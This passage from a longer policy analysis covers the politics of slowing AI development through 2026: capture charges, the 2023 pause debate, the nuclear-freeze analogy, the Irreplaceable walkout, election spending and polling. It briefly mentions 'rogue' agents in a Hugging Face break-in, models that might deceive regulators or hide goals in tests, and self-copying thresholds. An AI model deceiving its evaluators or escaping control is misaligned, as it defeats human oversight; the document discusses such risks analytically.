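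The charge of regulatory capture is that companies use warnings of extinction to obtain rules that favour large firms. This conflicts with part of Nature's argument, that talk of extinction weakens the case for regulation. If it does, a company cannot easily use it to obtain regulation. Both claims can be true only if companies want some rules and fear others.

The lobbying record suggests that the charges of distraction and self-interest have merit. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for licences that would have applied only to models above a certain scale of capability. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act. The company was inviting rules for powerful future systems while resisting them for the products it was selling, which is close to what the Stochastic Parrots authors had feared.

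The charge of regulatory capture fits the record less well after 2023, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Altman turned against compulsory approval before release. The company seems to have supported regulation in general more than specific rules, as is common in many industries.

Companies that played down the risk of extinction also had interests at stake. Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. The distraction argument was useful to a company that wanted to keep releasing open models. A financial motive would therefore discredit Clegg's reassurance as much as Altman's warning.

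Elon Musk's signature on the pause letter is the best example of a conflict of interest. He had incorporated his AI company, xAI, earlier the same month, and his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would mainly restrain OpenAI while everyone else caught up. These are good reasons to distrust Musk's motives, but not those of the retired academics whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed.

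### Warnings from people with little to gain

The idea that machines might escape human control is older than the companies now accused of using it as advertising, and some of its early proponents had no AI products to sell. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that a machine might pursue the goal people had given it instead of the one they wanted. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could improve its own design might far surpass human intelligence.

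Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Bengio is a university professor who has argued for restrictions on his own field. The signatories of the May 2023 statement also included philosophers, legal scholars and pandemic scientists, few of whom would profit if people thought AI was more powerful.

Such people can still benefit in other ways. Campaign groups raise money from people who are afraid, authors sell books, and a scientist who warns of catastrophe gets more invitations than one who expects steady progress. Sincere people can also be wrong. Their testimony counters the claim that the whole idea is marketing, but it cannot show how large the danger is.

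Others can exploit a warning even when it is sincere. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argued in 2023 that those who predicted extinction might have done so in good faith, but that people with different intentions were using them. This is probably the most defensible form of the self-interest charge, because it concerns who is writing the remedy and can be made without settling the scientific question.

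### From 2023 to September 2026

Critics in 2023 and in September 2026 often made the same accusation for opposite reasons. Many of the 2023 critics studied bias, labour conditions or the concentration of power, and wanted governments to regulate AI companies more strictly. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

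After Dario Amodei called for pacing, the loudest accusations of self-interest came from conservative publications and allies of President Trump, such as David Sacks, who wanted less government control. Critics on the left, such as Dave Karpf, also suspected the companies but wanted public authorities to control the pace. Agreeing that Amodei's call was self-serving therefore did little to settle what to do next.

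Critics also shifted their attention from the danger to the proposed remedy. In 2023 they mostly disputed the danger, and as late as November 2025 El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, questioned each step from an intelligence explosion to lethal misalignment. By September 2026 many critics accepted that AI agents were dangerous, though Trump was still calling the fear a hoax. They asked instead who would choose the evaluators, whether an agreement would break antitrust law, and what a slowdown meant. They could examine the remedy in this detail because Amodei had named specific measures, whereas the 2023 statement was only a sentence about risk.

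Its signatories had also given up nothing. In 2026 the companies let in outside evaluators and paused some training, and Anthropic later postponed its next model. These sacrifices make it less likely that the warnings were only advertising, although a company that is about to sell shares and wants to look responsible loses little from a short delay.

Politicians were more receptive to warnings of extinction in 2023 than in 2026. Within six months of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, the British government had held its AI summit and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. By 2026 the evidence of risk was much stronger, but the American president was more afraid of losing to China than of the technology.

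The distraction charge has weakened because present harms and extinction risk are now harder to separate. Campaigners against present harms and people who fear extinction can both cite the Hugging Face break-in. But the point about responsibility in "Stochastic Parrots" has become more relevant. Headlines about "rogue" agents put the blame on the software, although OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, built the test environment and missed the early signs.

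## Coalitions: who each goal brought together and whom it drove away

Anyone who wants to restrain AI has to decide how much to ask for. A modest demand, such as a disclosure rule, is easier to support, but an ambitious one may attract people who would never march for a disclosure rule. People who feared extinction from AI were already arguing about this in 2023.

### The AI Pause Debate

In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about whether to seek a pause. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members had worried about AI for years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They still disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause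 was possible and whether it would help. The summary groups their opinions into five positions:

| Position | What would happen | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple pause** | Companies stop for six months or somewhat longer | Progress jumps when the pause ends, and less careful rivals catch up |
| **Surgical pause** | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for about as long as their lead lasts | They may not recognise the moment, or know how far ahead they are |
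| **Regulatory pause** | Development stops until a regulator can examine new models | A model might deceive the regulator, or do harm during the examination |
| **Total stop** | Governments ban frontier models for as long as they can | Other countries continue, and training eventually becomes cheap enough for anyone |
| **No pause** | Development continues | Models that behave well in tests may be hiding other goals |

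The organisers found nobody to defend the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for one. Astral Codex Ten describes the letter as a watered-down compromise that people signed because they supported one of the stronger or more precise ideas behind it. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with early signatories support this account. The letter attracted a wide coalition by leaving the details open, and its supporters divided when they were asked for specifics.

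The case against a simple pause rested largely on what researchers call a compute overhang. During a pause, engineers would keep making faster and cheaper chips, although nobody could use them to train a larger model. When the pause ended, every company would use the accumulated improvement at once. One large jump would replace six months of small steps, which let people find faults in fairly simple systems. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, worried instead that a pause might never end, since some supposedly temporary moratoriums have become permanent.

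David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, later concluded that the terms had misled people and that many opponents were attacking something the pause's supporters had not proposed. He also came to think that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. If he was right, new evidence could persuade some opponents, as it partly persuaded Dario Amodei between 2023 and 2026.

### Whether to ask for less

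An anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for a conditional pause that would begin only when a model reached a set level of danger in standard tests. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could do 80 per cent of the tasks involved in copying itself, with 80 per cent reliability. The researcher expected such a condition to win much wider support than a ban on any model stronger than GPT-4, as did Evan Hubinger, who defended company safety policies a few weeks later.

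Supporters of an immediate pause replied that the two positions differed mainly in timing, since a model that failed the test would trigger a pause anyway. They argued that getting thousands of employees, several governments and the public to agree to stop could take years, so that work should begin before a model failed.

The two sides also disagreed about involving the public. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, wanted campaigners to take their case to voters, many of whom already disliked AI. The anonymous researcher feared that companies under public pressure would neglect the most important safety work in favor of work that looked better. Controversy could also leave governments deadlocked on measures they might otherwise have passed quietly.

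Others in the movement thought that a pause might be good policy but that calling for one was bad politics. They pointed to opponents of new housing, who usually ask for environmental reviews and consultations rather than a ban on building, and who have held up construction in San Francisco for decades. They argued that AI campaigners could likewise demand that companies prove a model safe before releasing it, and gain much of the delay without calling it a pause. Critics answered that nobody could supply such a proof, so the demand was a pause under another name. They added that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had succeeded while saying openly what they were against.

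Elmore's side also argued that someone who warns that AI could kill everyone and then asks for incident reports does not seem to believe the warning. In their view, demanding a pause shows that the speaker is serious, and it may stigmatize reckless development even if no government ever orders a pause.

Later events give each side some support. Companies accepted conditional pauses more readily than an unconditional one, as the researcher had expected. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which no law had made binding.

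### The radical flank effect

Even an unpopular demand might help a movement by making its other demands look reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderate ones. The effect is positive if the public sees the moderates as sensible by comparison, and negative if it blames them for what the radicals do.

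Herbert Haines, who introduced the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s, studied the money that American civil rights organisations received from outside donors. Moderate organisations received more as black radicalism grew in the 1960s, which suggests that some donors preferred to deal with moderates. But donors may also have given more because of the movement's victories or the violence against it, and these causes are hard to separate in the historical record.

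Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, tried to isolate a radical faction's effect on support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another faction of the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied whether the other faction used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, and whether it had a radical agenda.

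Participants supported the moderate group more when the other faction used radical tactics, because the moderate group then seemed less radical by comparison, which led participants to identify with it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

The campaign for an AI ban makes a radical demand but mostly uses ordinary tactics such as marches, petitions and bills. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that demanding a total stop will, by itself, make people warmer towards groups that ask for audits. They also don't show that violence is a sensible strategy, because they measured support for the moderate group, not for the movement's cause as a whole. Earlier research by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movement that used them.

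No published experiment appears to have tested the radical flank effect in the AI debate. Any effect might differ there because the moderates include the companies that the radicals want to stop. Someone who hears Sanders demand a ban could then see Anthropic's proposals as a reasonable compromise, or as an attempt to avoid real restrictions.

Some advocates of a pause instead expect an extreme demand to change which policies politicians consider possible. They cite Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net zero carbon emissions by 2025. In June 2019, two months after the group had blocked roads in central London, Parliament adopted a target of 2050. The timing suggests that the group influenced Parliament, but the government had asked its climate advisers to review the target in October 2018, before the group's first protests. Similarly, in the AI debate, Sanders and Casar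 announced their ban on 3 September 2026, and within ten days OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules and Amodei for a slowdown. However, the Hugging Face break-in that summer could have prompted all three.

### The nuclear freeze as a model

By 2026 some campaigners had stopped looking for a milder demand. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in The Nation's *Freeze AI!* that they should copy the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign, which succeeded politically because its demand was simple and ambitious.

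In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, wrote a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought most people avoided campaigns against a single weapon because these involved technical arguments and concessions by only one side. People could understand a halt by both superpowers without technical knowledge. It would also keep the balance between them, so supporters did not have to trust Soviet goodwill or accept American weakness.

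That year Randy Kehler and other peace activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. According to The Nation, 59 per cent of voters approved it, in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later referendums covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. The coalition included radical pacifists, retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. The historian Henry Maar considers religious groups its most important supporters.

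Lovely's account also shows how such a coalition can narrow. The House of Representatives passed a symbolic nuclear freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 to 149. Every major candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination then endorsed the freeze, and Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. Kehler came to regret the alliance with politicians who had used the freeze mainly to express dislike of Reagan. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence could make the same mistake, since Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda in January 2027.

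Historians and commentators disagree about what the freeze movement achieved. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. Lovely, following Maar, credits the movement with pushing Reagan towards arms control, which made it politically easier for Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate at home. The two countries eventually went further than a freeze, cutting their arsenals by more than 80 per cent. There is good evidence that the movement worried the White House. In April 1982 Reagan told protesters in a radio address that he was with them, while his national security adviser wrote that the administration should hide the attention it was paying them.

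It is harder to show that the movement caused the treaties. Gorbachev took power in 1985, after the campaign had faded, and he had his own economic reasons to spend less on weapons. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, may also have helped change Reagan's mind. He wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". A Freeze activist ran the film's publicity campaign, so the film's influence is hard to separate from the movement's.

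Conservatives have a stronger objection to the nuclear freeze. In 1983 NATO began to station new American missiles in Europe to answer Soviet missiles already aimed there. A freeze would have stopped the American missiles and left the Soviet ones in place. In the treaty of 1987, each side gave up its missiles of this type, and on this view Gorbachev agreed only because he had something to gain in return. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, revived the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Rothman was writing on 1 December, the day after Semafor reported on an anti-AI group's new campaign.

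The analogy also depends on who would have to stop. From the beginning, Forsberg called on both superpowers to halt, which answered the charge that a nuclear freeze would weaken only the United States. An AI freeze that applied only to American developers would be open to that charge.

### Irreplaceable and the October walkout

Irreplaceable, a group that veterans of climate organisations launched in the United States on 28 August 2026, has made the most use of the comparison. Its petition calls for "Freeze AI Now". On *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for its 20 October walkout, the group claimed that after the 1982 march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

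Irreplaceable appeals to supporters with everyday problems before it raises extinction. Its home page complains that AI is threatening jobs, making children less safe and raising electricity bills, and then accuses executives of building "a doomsday machine". Its three aims are a say for ordinary Americans in how companies use AI, a stake in the economy it creates, and a slowdown that would prevent systems from endangering humanity. This is a sensible way to recruit if the public cares more about other problems than about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI.

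The walkout's first list of 18 partner organisations reflects this breadth. National Nurses United is a trade union, and Public Citizen defends consumers. The Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch are environmental groups, and data centres have become a target for environmental campaigners. Women's March and UltraViolet campaign for women's rights, while Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow organise young people. Only a few partners, such as Stop the AI Race and David Krueger's organisation Evitable, exist mainly because of the danger from advanced AI. Irreplaceable later added four more partners, including the Campus Climate Network and New York Communities for Change.

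Few of these partners would have joined a campaign about extinction alone. Irreplaceable has built a broad alliance among progressives, but it is not yet a national one, since the list has no prominent conservative or religious organisation. Support from churches and Reagan voters made the nuclear freeze more than a campaign of the left.

Students at colleges across the country joined the walkout. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* reports that organisers expected more than 50 locations. They wanted new AI development to stop until the public had more say, a share of the benefits and stronger protection. The students at Florida A&M University worried mainly about surveillance and about employers who let AI reject job applicants. In Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanded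 "educators, not ed-tech", while a student who had walked out asked only for more regulation.

In Colorado, the organiser of a march at the School of Mines talked about climate change and jobs for programmers. A speaker in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" for data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. The headline of FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* misstates the organisers' demand, which the article reports was an immediate freeze on AI development.

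Turnout was modest in at least some places. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens of students took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. Forsberg's campaign drew a million people to Central Park, but it took two years to reach that size.

Protests focused only on extinction are more united but smaller. In London, Pause AI UK drew more than 300 marchers in February 2026 and hundreds more later in the year, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Nearly everyone quoted in the article talked about superintelligence or human extinction, and one man distinguished that danger from cybersecurity.

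Irreplaceable's partners agree on the freeze but may not agree on what should end it. A nurse might accept guarantees about staffing, and a student worried about surveillance might accept a privacy law. Neither measure would give Krueger any reason to think developers could control a superintelligence. If Congress offered some of these measures, the coalition could lose most of its members while the danger of extinction remained the same.

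"Freeze" is a slogan suited to campus rallies, but Irreplaceable's own programme suggests that the group expects to settle for less. *Our Plan* would recruit supporters in 2026, agree on a federal programme with labour, child safety and climate organisations in 2027, and press every candidate for a position in 2028. Its goal is binding regulation by 1 January 2030, including a legal barrier against systems that put humanity at risk. This may be good politics, but the timetable would be far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within two or three years.

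Irreplaceable's critics also doubt that it is a grassroots movement. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the group offered organisers $2,000 a week, that it does not disclose its donors, and that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. The pay is weak evidence, since most large campaigns pay organisers. The undisclosed donors are a more serious problem, because the group accuses a few rich people of deciding everyone's future. Students who joined because of data centres or surveillance may also want to know whether its donors have a different priority.

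### Left and right

Some AI safety advocates have tried from the start to avoid becoming part of the left. In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI spent six figures on advertising in Washington, with separate messages for different audiences, according to *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). The group used a clip of the Republican senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* reports that several conservative groups formed an alliance on AI in March 2026 to defend "children, workers, and creators".

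A ban on superintelligence has drawn support across party lines more easily as a statement than as a bill. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that hundreds of public figures from across the political spectrum, including Steve Bannon, signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition. The bill's leading sponsors, Sanders and Casar, are from the American left, and they combined the ban with a new federal department and the power to dissolve companies. A conservative who fears superintelligence could object to both additions.

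Republicans have been more willing to sponsor binding regulation. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin support the FRONTIER Act, Nathaniel Moran supports the AI Kill Switch Act, and Josh Hawley supports a liability bill. Regulation therefore has the broader coalition in Congress, although many Republicans want it only if federal rules override state rules.

The Future of Life Institute asks for different things in different campaigns. It organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, but its advertising campaign of February 2026, Protect What's Human, calls for "commonsense AI safety rules". In the institute's announcement, Hardin (2026) said the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute evidently thinks more voters in those states will support rules than a prohibition.

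### Company employees

People who build AI have also joined the milder campaigns in larger numbers. More than 1,300 employees signed the July 2026 request for ways to pace AI development, while several publicly endorsed Sanders and Casar's ban in September. The gap overstates the difference in opinion, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the pacing statement, whereas employees who backed the ban were asking Congress to prohibit what their employers say they want to build.

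Campaigners can still quote employees who do not support their remedy. Irreplaceable's walkout page quotes Amodei, Sam Altman and Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. None of the three was calling for a freeze. The page also quotes Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down".

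Irreplaceable has borrowed a diagnosis of the danger from people who reject its prognosis, Benford and Snow's term for a proposed solution. The quotations make the danger hard to dismiss as something only outsiders believe in, but they may also lead readers to ask why people who take it so seriously want a different solution. The campaign answers that these people are racing for money.

### Money for and against regulation

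The groups that have received the most money in American AI politics disagree about regulation, but neither of the two main networks wants a moratorium. Both use super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate their spending with candidates.

Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules and opposes a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025 (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). The network supports candidates from both parties through separate committees. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, planned to spend at least $10 million by spring 2026 on advertising for federal regulation (Axios,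 *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

Public First Action wants stronger oversight and transparency, and it too has committees for each party. In June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million and attributed a surge in donations to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the group $20 million by then and announced another $20 million in July. OpenAI's president and Anthropic were therefore funding opposite sides of an election, although both companies warned of the same danger.

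| Group | What it wants | Reported money |
|---|---|---|
| **Public First** | Stricter oversight of AI | More than $63 million spent on the midterm elections |
| **Leading the Future** | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million spent on the midterms |
| **Future of Life Institute** (Protect What's Human) | Federal and state safety rules | Up to $8 million planned |
| **Tomorrow Together** | Regulation, with support for Democrats | $2.5 million in advertising against two Republican senators |
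| **Guardrails Alliance** | Stronger safeguards | More than $1 million against two candidates |

The figures for the two main networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ashley Gold (2026) reported Tomorrow Together's campaign in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives the sum for Guardrails Alliance.

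Adding up such totals can count the same money twice, because committees often pass money to other committees, which then spend it. According to Libnanews, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, including $47 million to other committees. The sums were small compared with the more than $445 million that Elon Musk alone put into the elections.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Manhattan congressional primary in June. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him.

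Leading the Future's money made its opponents easier to organise. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. HR NEWS, citing Sledge's analysis, reports that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. A candidate can raise money by publicising an AI company's attacks, and Public First made that argument to its own donors.

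Advocates of regulation can take money from Anthropic, which their rules would bind, because the company expects to go on doing business under those rules. A developer is unlikely to fund a campaign to freeze its main work, so advocates of a freeze avoid the suspicion raised by Anthropic's $40 million but start with much less money for elections. Irreplaceable hopes to make up the difference with volunteers, and plans to ask every politician in 2028 to endorse a slowdown in exchange for the movement's support.

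## Public opinion: what polls, question wording and votes show

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it. They are more divided over a pause, with support ranging from just under half to about two-thirds depending on the question. Very few want to stop AI altogether. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Nearly all the results favoured limits, and some campaigners took them as a vote against AI itself.

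### Support for a pause

Soon after the pause letter of March 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about a pause on AI research, using several wordings. Between 58 and 61 per cent supported a pause and 19 to 23 per cent opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, used a somewhat more neutral wording and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. It also asked whether AI should have a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, and 70 per cent said yes.

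Regulation had a 19-point lead over the pause, partly because the answer options differed. A fifth of respondents were neutral about the pause, whereas the results on regulation include only yes, no and don't know. Among people who took a side, 67 per cent wanted the pause and 77 per cent wanted the regulator, a gap of 10 points.

In September 2026 the research company Public First (not the American political network of that name) ran a survey for Politico in six countries. Respondents could say that AI was already advanced enough and further development should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 48 per cent of Americans chose the pause and 31 per cent chose continued development. Support for the pause was between 45 and 51 per cent in every country, according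 to the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44 per cent chose the pause and 40 per cent chose continued development.

Of the Americans who took a side in Politico's survey, 61 per cent chose the pause, a slightly smaller share than in the Rethink Priorities survey three years earlier. The questions differ too much to show that support has fallen. But if the break-ins of summer 2026 had turned the public decisively towards a pause, Politico should have found more support.

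The largest figure for 2026 comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm that asked likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported it, including 63 per cent of Republicans. Respondents had to accept or reject the bill's pause and its ban together, so the result cannot show how much support each had.

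When surveys offer a slowdown as a separate option, people prefer it to a full stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the country needed it to compete and many expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. This fits Amodei's pacing proposal better than David Krueger's indefinite moratorium, though a pause with a clear condition for ending it might appeal to many of the same people.

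The most quoted figure of the autumn comes from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults say AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent that the pace is about right and 8 per cent that it is too slow. In December AP cited the 64 per cent in an article that covered both the regulation bills in Congress and Irreplaceable's campaign for a freeze. The figure is compatible with support for either, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want it slowed or stopped.

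Opinion on the speed of AI may also have changed less in 2026 than the news about AI did. In January, well before the Hugging Face break-in, 60 per cent of registered voters already said the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). This result is only roughly comparable with AP-NORC's, which was about the development of AI rather than its use.

### Support for regulation and self-governance

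Questions about regulation usually produce larger majorities, partly because they are less specific. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74 per cent of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that in May, 80 per cent of voters wanted regulation to put the public interest ahead of innovation. Someone who wants companies to report incidents could answer both questions the same way as someone who wants to ban superintelligence.

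Apparent support for self-governance depends on what pollsters ask. In December 2025, Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against blocking state AI laws, asked voters whether they trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that only 8 per cent of Democrats, 9 per cent of independents and 18 per cent of Republicans did. But when Fox News asked voters that month to choose a single overseer for AI, the industry itself came first with 28 per cent, ahead of state governments with 26, Congress with 24 and the president with 11, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

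A two-point lead is within the poll's margin of error, and the three public authorities together got 61 per cent. Respondents in the May poll could assign responsibility to more than one body, and 54 per cent gave a great deal to the industry and 51 per cent to the federal government. But "responsibility" can mean accountability as well as authority, so a voter who blames companies for dangerous products might well say the companies have a great deal of it.

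Many people who distrust the companies don't trust the government either. In January, 63 per cent of voters told Fox News that they lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. This may explain why CBS News found that people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question (paraphrased unless quoted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
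| **Spring 2023** | YouGov | US adults | Support or oppose a pause on AI research? | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| **2023** | Rethink Priorities | US adults | Same subject, more neutral wording | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
| **2023** | Rethink Priorities | US adults | Should AI be regulated as the FDA regulates medicines? | 70% yes, 21% no |
| **August 2023** | AI Policy Institute with YouGov (**campaigner**) | US adults | Can technology executives be trusted to regulate themselves? | 82% no |
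| **December 2025** | Demand Progress (**campaigner**) | 2,257 likely voters | Do you trust companies to "adequately prioritize safety"? | 8–18% yes, depending on party |
| **December 2025** | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| **March 2026** | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | "Do you think the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI"? | 74% no, 13% yes |
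| **May 2026** | Fox News | 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put the public interest or innovation first? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| **September 2026** | Data for Progress (progressive firm) | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| **September 2026** | Politico with Public First | More than 2,000 adults per country | Pause, or keep developing more powerful models? | US: 48% pause, 31% continue |
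| **September 2026** | CBS News with YouGov | 2,051 US adults | What should happen to the pace of AI development? | Slow down; very few want a complete stop |
| **September 2026** | AP-NORC | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

### What can inflate support

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, especially if they have no firm opinion. This matters when interpreting a survey by the campaigners at the Future of Life Institute (2025), in which majorities called the benefits of highly advanced AI a good reason to develop it and majorities also called the risks a good reason not to. Someone can reasonably believe both, but a campaigner on either side could quote only the half that supports their case.

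A survey published in July by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reversed the statement, and 49.5 per cent of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. Any agreement bias would have made AI look less acceptable to respondents than it is. Politico and AP-NORC mostly avoided this bias by making people choose between alternatives, whereas Data for Progress asked them to support or oppose one proposal.

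Support also looks higher when a question leaves out the drawbacks. People who want a pause may not have considered that it could delay a medical treatment or let a foreign competitor catch up. The Fox News question from December 2025 did mention competition with China, and about 80 per cent of voters still preferred careful development. But careful development is much easier to support than a pause. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Trump's voters in Politico's survey said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

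Many respondents have probably thought little about these questions before the pollster contacts them. The effect of age differs between polls. In AP-NORC's poll, adults under 30 expressed more concern about AI than those over 60. In Fox News polls, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than young voters to say in January that the use of AI was moving too fast, and in May to call regulation urgent (84 per cent to 69). In the December poll, however, young people more often favoured careful development. Age groups in a sample of 1,000 are small, so chance explains some of this inconsistency, but it would also arise if people were forming their opinions as they answered.

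Small changes in which answers pollsters count can matter as much as the question. Politico's headline figure was that 63 per cent of Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity, but this includes everyone who called the risk moderate. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about a high risk of extinction, and 33 per cent saw one, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Across Politico's six countries, about 26 per cent of people chose "moderate". If the American share was similar, excluding it leaves about 37 per cent, so the two polls mostly agree.

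In the ABC poll, 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, but 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 per cent of many lost jobs, and 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. A third of the country is still a remarkable number to see a high risk of everyone dying, but many who support a pause probably do so for other reasons.

A pollster could best measure the effect of the goal by asking randomly chosen groups about a pause, a law or voluntary rules and keeping everything else the same. Hoes and Gilardi varied headlines about AI in this way, but they measured worries about AI, not support for policies. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the three goals. The nearest substitute is the 2023 comparison, in which results from YouGov's wordings differed from one another by three points and from the result of Rethink Priorities'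 wording by seven to ten. Some of that larger gap could come from differences between the samples.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and took six governorships from Republicans, according to Lau and colleagues. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor.

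That makes 56 per cent, but voters can call any number of things a major factor. In the exit polls that CBS News (2026) published, about nine in ten voters called government corruption and the cost of living major factors. About six in ten said Trump was a factor in their vote for the House. When voters had to choose the most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

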